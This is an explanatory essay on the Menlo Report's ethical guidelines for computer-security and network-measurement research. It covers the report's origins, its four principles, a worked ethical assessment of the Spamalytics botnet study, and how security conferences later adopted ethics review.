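# The Menlo Report: research ethics for computing and its use as a model for AI research

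## Why computing researchers wrote the Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report* (2012) is a set of ethical guidelines for research on computers and networks. A group of computer scientists, lawyers and government officials wrote it between 2009 and 2012 with money from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It covers research on or through information and communication technology (ICT). The group was thinking mostly of work in network measurement and computer security, such as recording network traffic, scanning other people's machines and infiltrating criminals' malicious software. The group took three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement on research with human subjects, and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

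### The existing rules and whom they covered

The Belmont Report grew out of the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers deceived almost 400 African American men and denied them effective treatment for nearly 40 years. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission to write ethical guidelines, as Matthew Salganik recounts in *Four principles*, part of his textbook *Bit by Bit*. The commission's three principles are respect for persons (people decide for themselves whether to take part), beneficence (researchers weigh probable harms against probable benefits) and justice (burdens and benefits fall fairly). A federal regulation, the Common Rule, later gave these principles legal force for government-funded research on human subjects. It relies on review boards, which American universities call IRBs, to approve such research.

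Review boards oversee research on human subjects. The definition in force in 2012 says a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either "data through intervention or interaction with the individual" or "identifiable private information". Network researchers could conclude from this that they had no subjects. Someone who records packets as they pass a router doesn't talk to or treat anyone, and the recording consists of machine addresses, port numbers and fragments of content. In *Ethics governance development*, a history of how the report came about, Finn and Shilton (2023) quote one of the report's authors describing the usual view: "we're not working on humans, we're just working with bytes." Review boards often gave no better guidance. Another of the report's authors told Finn and Shilton that boards had dismissed projects as outside their remit or had given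 advice of little use.

### The disputes of 2006 to 2009

In October 2007 the Internet Measurement Conference held an evening session on ethics and law. Its invitation, *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Network Measurement* (2007), opened with Andre Broido's remark that "the only difference between Internet measurement research and hacking is intent." The organisers conceded that most people in the field were not lawyers and that even simple questions about measurement were hard to answer. Two papers at the same conference illustrate their concerns.

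One case concerned shared data. In 2006, Mark Allman, Vern Paxson and two colleagues described how they had anonymised traces (recordings of network traffic) from the internal networks of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory so that other researchers could use them. Designing the anonymisation and getting the laboratory's approval had taken months. Early in 2007, another team published a method for undoing such anonymisation and printed what it believed were the real addresses behind the disguised ones. Allman and Paxson responded that autumn with *Issues and Etiquette Concerning Use of Shared Measurement Data* (2007).

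Finn and Shilton call the response a rebuke, which describes its content better than its tone. Allman and Paxson said they did not wish to lay blame, admitted that they had released their data without stating what others were allowed to do with it, and thanked two members of the other team for comments on a draft. But they objected that the other team, fearing a conflict of interest, had not contacted the data's providers and so could not check its results. Nearly all the addresses it published for the Berkeley traces were wrong, although its method worked well on traffic it had recorded itself. Allman and Paxson proposed that researchers should attack a dataset's anonymisation only with the provider's consent, check the results with the provider and not publish the recovered addresses. They wanted reviewers and conference committees to enforce these rules.

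Allman and Paxson worried most about the supply of data, because someone would now have to defend the research community to the laboratory's management before the laboratory released any more. They listed users' privacy among their concerns but did not treat the people behind the addresses as research subjects.

The other paper, *Legal issues surrounding monitoring during network research* (Sicker, Ohm and Grunwald, 2007), was about the law. It came out of a conversation in which Ohm, a law professor and former federal computer-crime attorney, told his two computer-science colleagues that some measurements they were considering might break federal law. People whose privacy a researcher invaded could sue, prosecutors could bring felony charges, and none of the statutes made an exception for science. *Conducting Cybersecurity Research Legally and Ethically* (2008), by Burstein, a legal scholar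 at Berkeley, explained the three federal statutes on communications privacy in more detail.

| Statute | What it restricts | Consequence for a researcher, as Burstein read it in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act | Intercepting the contents of communications in real time | Recording full packets needs consent, or an exception that lets network operators protect their own systems |
| Pen Register/Trap and Trace statute | Intercepting addressing information in real time | Recording only the addresses raises much the same problem, with a similar exception |
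| Stored Communications Act | Disclosure of customers' communications and records by providers that serve the public | Such a provider takes a risk in posting a trace online, since any government body, perhaps even a state university, could download it |

Burstein's conclusion was milder than the table suggests. He thought the law prohibited few research activities outright and that the main obstacle was working out which statute applied. He wanted Congress to create an exception for cybersecurity research, similar to the provisions that let researchers obtain health records. Finn and Shilton attribute the same view to Ohm and his co-authors, but Burstein reports that Ohm's group considered legislative reform probably unnecessary. Burstein also warned that review boards often did not know the field and that a lawful study could still be unethical. He later joined the group that wrote the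 Menlo Report.

Tor is an anonymity network that sends a user's traffic through a chain of routers, normally three, so that no single router should reveal both who the user is and what they are requesting. For *Shining Light in Dark Places*, McCoy, Bauer and colleagues ran one of these routers. For four days in December 2007, it relayed about 709 gigabytes of traffic leaving the network, and a program saved the first 150 bytes of each packet. For fifteen days in January 2008, it worked at the entrance or in the middle of the chain and logged the addresses of the machines on either side of it. The researchers counted 7,571 users on one day. Over the fifteen days, they found users from 126 countries, many of which are known for censoring the internet.

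The team had thought about privacy. It kept only enough of each packet to identify the type of traffic, and reasoned that in most cases the logs could not connect a sender with a receiver. (The paper gives both 20 and 96 bytes as the maximum content captured per packet.) The work also helped users. It exposed a router whose operator was harvesting e-mail passwords, and Tor added options to warn about or block the insecure protocols involved. The university did ask the team to shut its router down, but because of complaints about Tor users' activity through it, such as attempted hacking and alleged copyright infringement.

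The reaction outside the university was harsher. Soghoian (2008), in *Researchers could face legal risks for Tor network snooping*, reported that the researchers had not sought a legal review or consulted their human subjects committee, and that violating the Wiretap Act carried up to five years in jail. Moore (2008), replying on a Tor mailing list under the same title, called the article scaremongering. He said the law was unclear and doubted that a prosecutor would take the case unless someone claimed damages. Neither man could point to a precedent.

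Grunwald and Sicker, who co-wrote the Tor study, had written the paper on wiretap law with Ohm the year before, and McCoy and colleagues cite it when discussing privacy. Ignorance of the law therefore explains little here. The field lacked any settled expectation that researchers would consult a lawyer or a review board before a study of this kind.

Other work caused similar unease, including a 2008 study in which researchers took over part of a network of spam-sending computers. Conference committees were receiving papers that were technically good but ethically doubtful, and they had no guidelines for judging them. One committee member recalled that rejecting a paper on ethical grounds left its authors confused. There was also a fear of imitation, because researchers who read about doubtful methods in published papers were concluding that they could use them too. Finn and Shilton's interviewees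 largely agreed that no single catastrophe prompted the project.

### The working group

PREDICT, a data-sharing programme of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), provided the money and meeting rooms. The programme, in full the Protected Repository for the Defense of Infrastructure Against Cyber Threats, gave security researchers access to large sets of real network data, for instance from internet providers, and handled the legal and ethical arrangements between researchers and data providers. Its researchers were collecting the sort of sensitive data that the disputes had been about. Inconsistent decisions by review boards were also a problem for the DHS, which relied on the boards to vet the projects it funded. The department invited comments on a draft in December 2011. Its notice, *Submission for Review and comment*, described the report as work in support of PREDICT.

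*What's Belmont Got To Do With It?* (2009), a blog post from CAIDA, a network-measurement centre at the University of California San Diego, gives a first-hand account of the opening workshop. Over two days, participants heard from review boards, then from researchers with awkward cases, then from attorneys. Two smaller groups then compared the cases with the Belmont Report and reached quite different results. The stated aim was to have guidelines in place before a disaster. CAIDA's *The Menlo Report and its Companion bring ethical guidelines to ITC research* (2012) more openly expressed a related hope, to get ahead of "legislative overreaction".

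Finn and Shilton are the best source for what happened in between. They wrote to all 15 people whom the report names as participants, heard back from 12 and interviewed 11 of them in 2018. These interviews cover most of the small group, but they rely on memories of events from seven to nine years earlier and leave out people who dropped out along the way. Some details remain uncertain, including how long the meetings went on. The interviewees estimated that there were 10 to 12 meetings, held roughly quarterly between 2009 and 2011, whereas *The Menlo Report* gives sixteen months for the whole series.

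The workshops took place the day before or after PREDICT's own project meetings, which largely decided who came. One participant remembered about 50 people at the first sessions, some 40 of them computer scientists and the rest lawyers or members of review boards. Of the final 15, Finn and Shilton count six computer scientists, four lawyers or legal scholars, two DHS employees and two specialists in research protection, which leaves one person unaccounted for. The two lead authors, David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally, were paid for part of their time, and most of the others were volunteers. One of the lawyers, Lee Tien, came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that was then fighting the DHS in court over data collection.

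The group that wrote the Menlo Report included few ethicists and no social scientists or representatives of the public. The coordinators said they had approached scholars in ethics-related fields and found no volunteers. The group also did not include the researchers whose studies had caused the trouble. One author later said that a second attempt would need serious funding, more points of view and more open conflict.

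This is hard to reconcile with *Four principles*, where Salganik writes that the DHS created a "blue-ribbon commission" in 2010. The workshops had begun by June 2009, and most participants already worked in or around the department's own programme. IMPACT's term (IMPACT is the later name of PREDICT) is "informal, grassroots process", which understates the department's role. A DHS official organised the meetings, the DHS paid for them, and two of its employees are among the named participants. A funder assembled the working group largely from its own research community. The report's authority rests on the group's knowledge of the field, and citing it as the verdict of a representative national body gives it a standing it never had. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent DHS policy.

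### Two decisions and the objections to them

The first decision was to treat network data as data about people, and so to build on the Belmont Report. This was decided early, since the title of the opening workshop already contained the words "Protection of Human Subjects", and its purpose was to interpret Belmont for internet research. The group admired how well Belmont's three principles had held up through decades of change in medicine and social science, and knew that the principles had led to regulation. Review boards also already existed. The group wrote that it deliberately did not explore other ethical frameworks. Finn and Shilton suspect that the absence of ethicists contributed to this choice, which is plausible, though the organisers had chosen Belmont before anyone could have persuaded them otherwise.

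One author compared a researcher who claims to work only with bytes to a medical scientist who claims to work only with blood samples. *The Menlo Report* uses the wording of the Common Rule to argue that computing research can involve human subjects. "Intervention" includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, and that could include their computer. "Private information" includes behaviour in a setting where people reasonably expect that nobody is recording, and that could include their electronic communications. The group also went beyond the regulation and proposed asking whether a study could harm humans, whether or not they are its subjects. Under that test, malware on a victim's machine, a medical implant or the controller of a power plant can all matter, even where a review board would find no human subject.

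Several members raised objections. One was that the whole approach invited regulation and would create a huge bureaucracy, with every project going to a review board. Some computer scientists doubted that guidelines could hold in a field where norms differed from person to person and from year to year. A lawyer found harms and benefits more abstract in security research than in medicine, and was unsure what consent means when people give it by clicking through terms of service. The boards' competence was also a problem. Some had approved studies that may have broken the law, while others allowed researchers to deceive people but forbade them to record the identifying data they needed for usable results.

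The objection that has held up best concerns harm to the public at large. One researcher pointed out that criminals, unlike cancer, can read published research and change their behaviour. A study can be harmless to everyone whose data it uses and still help an attacker once published, and a board that looks only for risks to subjects will miss this. The group's wider test partly answers the objection, but a board still needs technical knowledge to apply it. The decision also did not settle the underlying question for the field. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) cites work in which Pauley and McDaniel find that large-scale measurement inevitably involves human subjects and still count consent and data protection among the unresolved problems.

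The second decision was to add a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest. The Menlo Report says that Belmont already implies this principle under beneficence, but that ICT research needs it spelled out because many laws may apply to one study, laws conflict between countries, the people affected are hard to identify, and the law may diverge from the public interest. The interviews add a more political reason. Some members believed that existing law protected network data well enough and that human-subjects rules would be redundant. One lawyer would have told researchers only to stay within the law. Others worried that boards would approve illegal work and expose their institutions to legal risk. Finn and Shilton interpret the principle as a compromise between the members who favored relying on the law and those who wanted network data under human-subjects protection. Some of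 the authors also called it a compromise, but one that dealt with the poor fit between Belmont's guidance and network research. The printed and political reasons are compatible, since the members who favored relying on the law would have wanted a clause about legal complexity.

Under this compromise, the Menlo Report puts law and public interest in one principle. Its authors knew that the two can conflict, and several had written before 2012 that legal and ethical norms are not the same thing. But they did not say which should prevail when a statute forbids a study that would serve the public, or permits one that would harm it. Individual researchers, conference committees and review boards had to decide.

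## How to assess a study by the four principles

To assess a study under *The Menlo Report*, a researcher first asks whether it could harm anyone, even if it has no human subjects. The researcher then lists everyone the work may affect and tests the study against the four principles. The report describes these tests in general terms, but its companion volume, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), provides questions for each principle and describes 21 real cases.

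### Stakeholder analysis

Asking about harm changes how a researcher judges data. An internet address on a network map may belong to a router, while one on a list of infected computers points to a victim of crime. Bailey and colleagues therefore warn against judging risk only by whether a record leads directly to a named person.

Before applying any principle, the researcher carries out a stakeholder analysis, which means listing everyone the study may help or harm. *The Menlo Report* names these parties:

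- researchers, who want to pursue and publish the work
- human subjects, affected non-subjects and ordinary users, including victims of a crime under study
- malicious actors
- owners of networks and platforms, who can sometimes consent on their customers' behalf
- law enforcement agencies
- other parts of government, including the military and intelligence services
- society as a whole

Malicious actors are on the list because published research can help them, and the researcher studies their interests to avoid serving them. They can use even a paper about a flaw in their malware to repair it.

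Bailey and colleagues also sort the parties by role. Primary stakeholders are the people who ultimately benefit or are harmed, secondary stakeholders are intermediaries such as service providers, and key stakeholders, including the researchers and any attackers, can make the project succeed or fail. For complicated criminal cases, the companion volume suggests two sets of lists, one for well-meaning parties and one for hostile ones. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), which builds on Menlo's principles, divides stakeholders only into direct and indirect, which is enough for a first draft. Sorting by role takes longer, but it shows who could consent for others and who could help if something went wrong.

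### Respect for persons: consent and its waiver

The usual test of respect for persons is informed consent. The researcher explains the project and its risks in language that a 14-year-old could follow, and subjects agree freely and can withdraw without penalty. Their consent covers one purpose. For example, people might allow their traffic data to be used for research on national security, but not for research on raising their provider's revenue. One member's consent does not cover the rest of the group, and a researcher may not obtain consent by promising better service or threatening worse service.

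Much ICT research cannot meet this test. Nobody can ask the millions of people whose traffic crosses a major link, or the owners of hundreds of thousands of infected home computers. The researcher can then ask a review board for a waiver of consent. *The Menlo Report* takes the conditions from the Common Rule as it stood in 2012 (applicants should check the current wording), and all four must hold:

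1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
3. The researcher could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
4. Where appropriate, the subjects receive further information afterwards.

On the third condition, Bailey and colleagues insist that "impracticable" means more than difficult or inconvenient. Under the fourth, boards often require researchers to notify people and let them have their data destroyed. Researchers who study crime often ask to skip this step too. They may argue that learning of a deception would hurt people more than a real attack would. The board then has to weigh that claim against the value of the research, and it should be wary because researchers also have a personal interest in avoiding an awkward conversation.

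### Beneficence: finding, weighing and mitigating harm

For each party on the list, the researcher looks for possible damage to information and systems, and to people's privacy, reputation, finances, feelings and legal rights. As a shortcut, *The Menlo Report* suggests reading the laws that apply to the study to see which interests they protect. It adds that the law lags behind technology and will miss some harms.

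The researcher then weighs the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, excluding benefits to the researcher. Boards are supposed to compare the risks with those people already face in normal computer use. If malware might escape from a laboratory, for example, the comparison is with the crashes and infections that computer users already experience. Taken literally, this baseline lets a study impose more risk as the internet becomes more dangerous.

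The standard for these judgements is the "reasonable researcher", who "exercises the knowledge, skills, attention, and judgment that the community requires". This works only where the community has a settled view, so it can't be used to decide which of two careful teams in the companion volume acted more reasonably. Both teams studied botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. A team at the University of Washington stopped much of its work, giving up useful research, when it realised that an attacker could use the team's own infected machines to harm others. A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, accepted risk in order to warn victims. It took over a botnet for ten days in 2009 and collected 70 gigabytes of data that the botnet had stolen, including login details for 8,310 accounts at financial and commercial institutions, which it handed to internet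 providers and the authorities.

Finally, researchers prepare for harm that happens anyway. They list the people to notify, plan for unlikely disasters, and protect sensitive records until they are no longer needed, then destroy them. If they cannot reach every victim, they can tell the service providers who can.

### Justice: fair selection and the timing of disclosure

Researchers may not target people for convenience, or because of attributes such as religion, health or technical skill that are unrelated to the research question. They may still favour people who are willing to take part and understand the technical issues.

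*The Menlo Report* also treats the disclosure of software flaws as a matter of fairness, because publication can help attackers before it helps users. Bailey and colleagues describe a race between attackers exploiting the flaw and owners fixing it. The researcher estimates how quickly each side would act, then picks the time and manner of disclosure that would cause the least harm.

In 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses. The affected software served between 40% and 70% of internet users. He coordinated repairs before presenting the details and made a controversial request that other researchers not speculate in the meantime. In 2009, an anonymous researcher tried for about two weeks to explain a set of flaws in Kloxo, a program for managing web servers, to its manufacturer, then gave up and published full instructions. Within days, attackers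 hit several sites that used the program, and one British host lost more than 100,000 accounts. An unresponsive manufacturer makes the decision about disclosure harder, but the people harmed in this case were mostly customers who had no part in the dispute.

### Respect for law and public interest

Legal due diligence means finding out which laws, contracts and usage policies apply and designing the study to respect them. Researchers need not reach legal conclusions themselves, but they have to raise the legal questions. Bailey and colleagues advise them to start with the people whose interests the law protects, and not to choose a jurisdiction for its lenient laws. Even if a review board waives consent, laws on interception and trespass may still require it.

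Transparency requires researchers to explain why they need the data or the interaction, how they will use the results and how they assessed the risks. Accountability requires them to document their methods, data and ethical evaluation, and to share these outside the team as far as is safe.

The companion volume contains dozens of questions. These are among the most useful, in shortened form:

| Step | Questions from Bailey and colleagues |
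|---|---|
| Stakeholder analysis | Who owns or controls the machines and data? Who would suffer if the study revealed a flaw or interrupted a service? |
| Respect for persons | Has the purpose changed since people consented? Would asking for consent spoil the results, or only cause the researcher trouble? |
| Beneficence | Would a simulated or isolated network give the same results? At what point would the researchers stop? What would oblige them to report a leak? |
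| Justice | Does one group carry the burden while another benefits? Could anyone use the results to discriminate? |
| Law and public interest | Does the study involve unauthorised access? Can the public read the assessment of risks and benefits? Can the people affected ask for information? |

### A worked example: Spamalytics

In the spring of 2008, researchers in San Diego and Berkeley set out to measure how many people buy from spam. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) added eight of their own machines to a botnet called Storm. These machines relayed the criminals' instructions to the infected computers that sent the spam. As the instructions passed through, the team replaced the links in the messages, so that anyone who clicked reached the team's own imitation of the criminals' website.

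The team's machines received connections from 75,869 infected computers, and the three spam campaigns totaled about 469 million e-mails. About 348 million of these advertised a pharmacy and led to 28 attempted purchases. The rest were meant to trick people into installing Storm, but the team had replaced it with a harmless program, which ran on 541 computers.

The team defended its conduct in a footnote and one long paragraph, arguing mainly that "we strictly reduce harm". The same people would have received the same spam without the study, because infected computers switched to other relays when one failed. The team's machines sent no spam and infected nobody. People who clicked reached a site that would not infect them or take their card details. The paper appeared four years before *The Menlo Report*, and Bailey and colleagues list it as a case without judging it. The assessment below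 applies the later tests to it.

The team's defence is mostly about people who receive spam, but a stakeholder analysis also includes the owners of the infected computers, Storm's operators, e-mail providers and a legitimate postcard company whose site the criminals had copied. Other stakeholders are the company that registered the team's web addresses after the researchers convinced it that they weren't spammers, and antivirus firms, several of which spent effort on detecting the harmless program.

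The study is weakest on respect for persons. Nobody consented, and visitors did not know they had reached a research site. The third condition for a waiver clearly holds, because asking for consent first would have ruined the measurement. The first two are arguable. The site took no names or payment details, but it logged visits and the contents of shopping baskets. All but one of the 28 attempted purchases were for male-enhancement products, which is sensitive information if anyone can trace it to a person.

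The fourth condition looks unmet. A visitor who tried to pay saw an ordinary error page, and the paper describes no later notice to anyone. The people who had just run an unknown program from an e-mail would have benefited most from a warning. The team could have argued that a warning might alert Storm's operators, but that argument is not in the paper.

The study does better on beneficence. It added little risk, and the team blocked its machines from joining other attacks. It also had a real benefit, because nobody had published a well-documented measurement of how often spam leads to a sale. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5% of the network, which implies sales of roughly $7,000 a day for the whole pharmacy campaign. An IBM expert, by contrast, had put Storm's earnings at millions of dollars a day. The team's estimate rests on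 very few purchases, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates elsewhere.

Still, the argument that the spam would have gone out anyway could also excuse the participation of anyone whom a criminal network can easily replace. The stronger argument is that the team's changes made some of the spam safer. The paper also mentions no attempt to notify the owners of the infected computers, who gained nothing directly from the study.

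Justice raises few problems, because the criminals chose the recipients and people who receive spam stand to gain from better defences against it.

The team took legal advice from Erin Kenneally, later a lead author of *The Menlo Report*, and said its experiments were consistent with US legal doctrine. It avoided copying the postcard company's graphics. But it did not publish its legal reasoning, and it discussed only US law although people around the world responded to the spam. The paper is otherwise open about its methods and results. A board could reasonably have approved the study on condition that the team write down its legal analysis and either warn visitors or justify not warning them.

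### Where the method gives no answer

Another board could have refused, arguing that researchers should never deceive people or relay criminals' instructions, no matter how little harm results. *The Menlo Report* cannot settle this disagreement because it does not rank its principles. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, point out that anyone using a list of principles also needs rules for which ones take priority when they conflict. They compare moral reasoning based on outcomes with moral reasoning based on duties and rights, and construct three cases in which the two lead to different conclusions.

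In the first case, researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Nobody can repair the flaw, and by assumption nobody will ever exploit it. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life, but if the researchers publish, frightened patients may refuse it or have it removed. If the researchers stay silent, patients cannot make an informed choice. Beneficence therefore favours silence, while respect for persons favours disclosure.

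In the second case, thieves have stolen data from a company that matches applicants with jobs. Researchers could use the data to find and help correct racial and gender bias, but many applicants have asked for every copy to be deleted. People who reason from outcomes would favour the study, while those who reason from rights would forbid it. In the third case, a member of a conference committee reads a confidential submission about a serious flaw in their employer's product. Telling the employer would protect millions of users but break a promise to the committee.

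Kohno and colleagues deliberately left out cases in which both kinds of reasoning agreed, so the three dilemmas show that the principles can conflict but not how often they do. Real researchers also have more than two options, such as taking the implant case to the medical regulator or the submission to the committee's chairs. Someone still has to decide which principle takes priority.

When law and public interest conflict, *The Menlo Report* asks researchers only for an "ethically defensible justification" and a readiness to accept the consequences. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) give a practical example in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*. They planned to test commercial online age-check systems by having participants wear simple disguises and present various identity cards. They had prepared for the main US anti-hacking statute, but fraud law turned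 out to be the harder obstacle. Federal wire fraud requires a material deception, an intent to defraud, an interstate communication and a scheme that would deprive the victim of money or property if it succeeded. Because the Supreme Court has counted confidential business information as property, a researcher who earns nothing from a deception may still be at risk. Courts have treated such cases inconsistently, and some have been more lenient. One federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim over undercover reporting partly because the reporters' only scheme was to expose bad practices.

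The public has an interest in knowing whether age checks work, particularly where a state makes them compulsory. Xiao and colleagues point out that the same state might be tempted to prosecute researchers who question the checks. Universities, funders and publishers may also back away from work that somebody has called unlawful, even on weak grounds. Telling a doctoral student to accept the consequences therefore leaves the legal risk with the person least able to bear it, and the study will probably never happen. The problem also affects the worked example, because Xiao and colleagues include a related study of Storm by the same team in their survey of research that uses deception.

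Kohno and colleagues nevertheless defend the report as a place to begin, because the people who apply it "do not need to become ethicists". This is fair, since a student who has never read moral philosophy can list stakeholders and check four conditions for a waiver. In the Spamalytics case, those two steps alone reveal people and duties that an experienced team left out of its own defence. The steps are less help when two informed people disagree. The security researchers among Kohno and colleagues had repeatedly seen conference committees split over whether a paper was ethical, and they say they lacked the language to analyse such disputes until they worked with a philosopher.

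## How conferences and review boards have used the report

### Why the report never became a rule

No law or regulation has ever required researchers to follow *The Menlo Report*. DHS, which sponsored the work, published the draft on 28 December 2011 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice gave the public 60 days to comment and did not propose any regulations (DHS, 2011).

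The department received sixteen comments, though its later breakdown of who sent them adds up to eleven. One came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog group says DHS privacy guidance allows researchers to break the law* (2012), EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, objected that the draft let researchers make decisions "contrary to law" and merely encouraged them to "accept responsibility". EPIC wanted the department to follow statutes such as the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle personal data. It said non-binding principles were "not enforceable and provide few rights for individuals".

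DHS's *Response to Comments Received* (2012) answered the worry that federal analysts would use the report to get around privacy law. It stated that the report was not official DHS policy, that the department had no authority to permit anything in the name of ethical research, and that the guidance was mainly for academic and private researchers. But the department did not dispute that the principles were unenforceable. It told other critics that the report's purpose was to advocate principles, "not to define enforcement mechanisms", and it declined to take a position on direct conflicts between law and ethics. The report's final text still leaves researchers to resolve those conflicts themselves, which is close to what Rotenberg had objected to.

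In response to other comments, the working group agreed to make clear that researchers cannot waive consent themselves, to explain why it did not demand zero risk, and to cut a discussion of organisations' privacy that commenters had found inconsistent.

Finn and Shilton describe the 2011 notice as the start of a rulemaking that DHS did not complete, though judging by the notice, it had barely begun. One of the report's authors, who later worked for the department, told them that someone should have led the process but that it would have been "a heavy lift". The agencies that fund computer science never formally adopted the recommendations either. Some of the authors regretted this, while others had never wanted regulation. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) note in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that DHS has since marked the report as archived and has not replaced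 it.

### How conferences took over

Computer security researchers publish mainly at conferences, so programme committees have real power over them because they can reject their papers. After finishing the report, its authors went on what one of them called a "socialization tour" of conferences and workshops.

The table combines dates from Finn and Shilton with dates from *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, for which Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) analysed 99 calls for papers and submission guidelines from the four leading security conferences. These are the last four conferences in the table. Some of the entries on Menlo come from Sri Ramulu and colleagues, who read the 2024 calls.

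| Conference | First ethics requirement | First reference to Menlo |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Measurement Conference | 2009 | 2019 |
| Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) | 2011 | Not reported |
| USENIX Security | 2013 | By 2024 |
| Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) | 2015 or 2016 (the two histories differ) | By 2024 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) | 2017 | 2022 |
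| ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) | 2017 | Not in 2024, when it linked to the ACM's own code of ethics |

Two of the requirements are older than the report. In 2009, the year the Menlo workshops began, the Internet Measurement Conference told authors to consider ethical standards, and two of the future Menlo authors sat on its programme committee. In 2011, SOUPS started asking authors to state whether a review board had approved their work. The 2013 USENIX Security rule, which asked authors of human-subjects papers to disclose any ethics review, follows so directly from the Common Rule that it could have been written without the Menlo Report.

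Conferences were also slow to name the report. IEEE S&P first did so ten years after publication, which Hantke and colleagues take as a sign that the debates behind Menlo had stayed within a small group. Their interviewees found the report hard to act on and too tied to the problems of its time. One Menlo author told Finn and Shilton that the ethics statements at top conferences were "a clear victory", but another denied that the security community had ever agreed on the subject. The dates suggest that the authors had influence early on as committee members, and that the report itself became useful later, when committees wanted a text to cite.

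### Encore and the hypocrite commits

Two controversial studies increased the demand for such a text. Burnett and Feamster's Encore, presented at a networking conference in 2015, used people's browsers to measure web censorship without their knowledge. When someone visited a page containing the researchers' code, their browser requested material from another site, and whether the request succeeded indicated whether that site was blocked. Critics worried that repressive governments might think visitors had requested banned material themselves.

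Burnett and Feamster wanted to learn about networks, so the visitors were affected non-subjects in Menlo's sense. Finn and Shilton observe that the prominent disputes in network measurement since 2012 have been about such people. A review board that asks only about human subjects can easily miss them. In 2020, Macnish and van der Ham used Encore as one of two cases showing what goes wrong when boards lack technical expertise.

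The conference published the Encore paper with a statement of ethical concerns on its first page. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed saw such a statement as a useful warning. Others thought it set a bad precedent and pointed out that authors also post their papers on public servers without the statement.

In the "hypocrite commits" study, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code changes to the Linux kernel to test whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into an open-source project. They did not ask the kernel's developers for consent, had no review board approval, and had not realised that they were experimenting on people. During peer review for IEEE S&P, they were advised to contact their board, which ruled that the work did not involve human subjects. The conference accepted the paper for 2021, but the authors withdrew it after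 the kernel's developers objected.

The board's decision could fit the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, because a board could regard code review as a process and not as information about a person. Menlo's broader question, whether the study could harm anyone, is easier to answer. The developers spent time on changes sent in bad faith, and a flaw that got through could have reached people who run Linux. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite the conference's statement on the affair and conclude that a board's ruling may not be enough to settle whether a security study is ethical.

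Their interviews with 24 security researchers reveal more ordinary problems with review boards. Some researchers, in companies or outside the United States, had no board to ask. One mentioned waits of about three months, and another had seen colleagues tell a board as little as possible to get an easy approval. A few had received useful suggestions from their boards. It is not known how often boards apply Menlo. The report's authors discussed a follow-up study on this but never carried it out, and one of them suspected that few computer science projects reach a board.

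### Conference ethics committees

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up ethics committees in 2022. USENIX Security's first committee was semi-formal and had 15 experienced reviewers from different fields. NDSS later formed one, while CCS leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

The ethics committees work in much the same way. A reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and question its authors, and the committee makes a recommendation. The programme chairs decide whether to accept the paper. Nine of the 20 people interviewed by Hantke and colleagues mentioned the hypocrite commits as a reason for the growing attention to ethics. One senior member called the commits only "a catalyst" for changes already under way. Conferences had also grown too large for the whole programme committee to meet in one room and discuss every paper, as it used to.

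Ethics committees have two weaknesses. They depend on reviewers to notice a problem, and a reviewer absorbed in the technical content may not. They also see a study only after the researchers have done it, when the researchers can still send a missing notice to a software maker but cannot undo the mistreatment of participants. Several junior researchers wanted to consult a committee earlier. Two senior members recalled that a service for this had closed, partly because few people used it. The service was also unlikely to reach authors who saw no ethical problem in their work.

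For its 2025 conference, USENIX Security also wrote guidelines that encourage authors to consider each of Menlo's four principles for each stakeholder as they prepare a paper. When the principles conflict, authors should explain how they chose, and the guidelines refer them to the trolley-problem paper by Kohno, Acar and Loh. Approval by a review board is not enough, because boards are not "expected to understand computer security research well". USENIX adds that sometimes the right decision is not to do the study, or not to publish it. It also says researchers act unethically if they foresee harm, go ahead anyway and then describe how others might avoid it.

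### What published papers report

For the most detailed count so far, Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, before any of the conferences required ethics sections. Three researchers coded the papers by hand, using Menlo's companion volume to define each principle. They coded the first 30 papers together, and two of them then independently coded the papers up to number 460. One researcher coded each remaining paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total.

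The coders recorded what a paper mentioned, which doesn't show that the study met a principle. One paper can appear in several rows.

| Principle | What the coders looked for | Papers | Share of 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed consent | 89 | 7.7% |
| Respect for persons | Protection of vulnerable people | 11 | 1.0% |
| Beneficence | Balancing or reducing risks | 159 | 13.8% |
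| Beneficence | Confidentiality | 110 | 9.5% |
| Justice | Fairness and equity | 18 | 1.6% |
| Justice | Compensation of participants | 79 | 6.8% |
| Respect for law and public interest | Compliance with laws | 56 | 4.9% |

In all, 839 papers (72.7%) did not discuss ethics. Most of them offered proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws, which makes the omission less serious. A proof, for example, has no participants whose consent is needed. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, and all but 17 mentioned approval by a review board, but only 64 mentioned informed consent.

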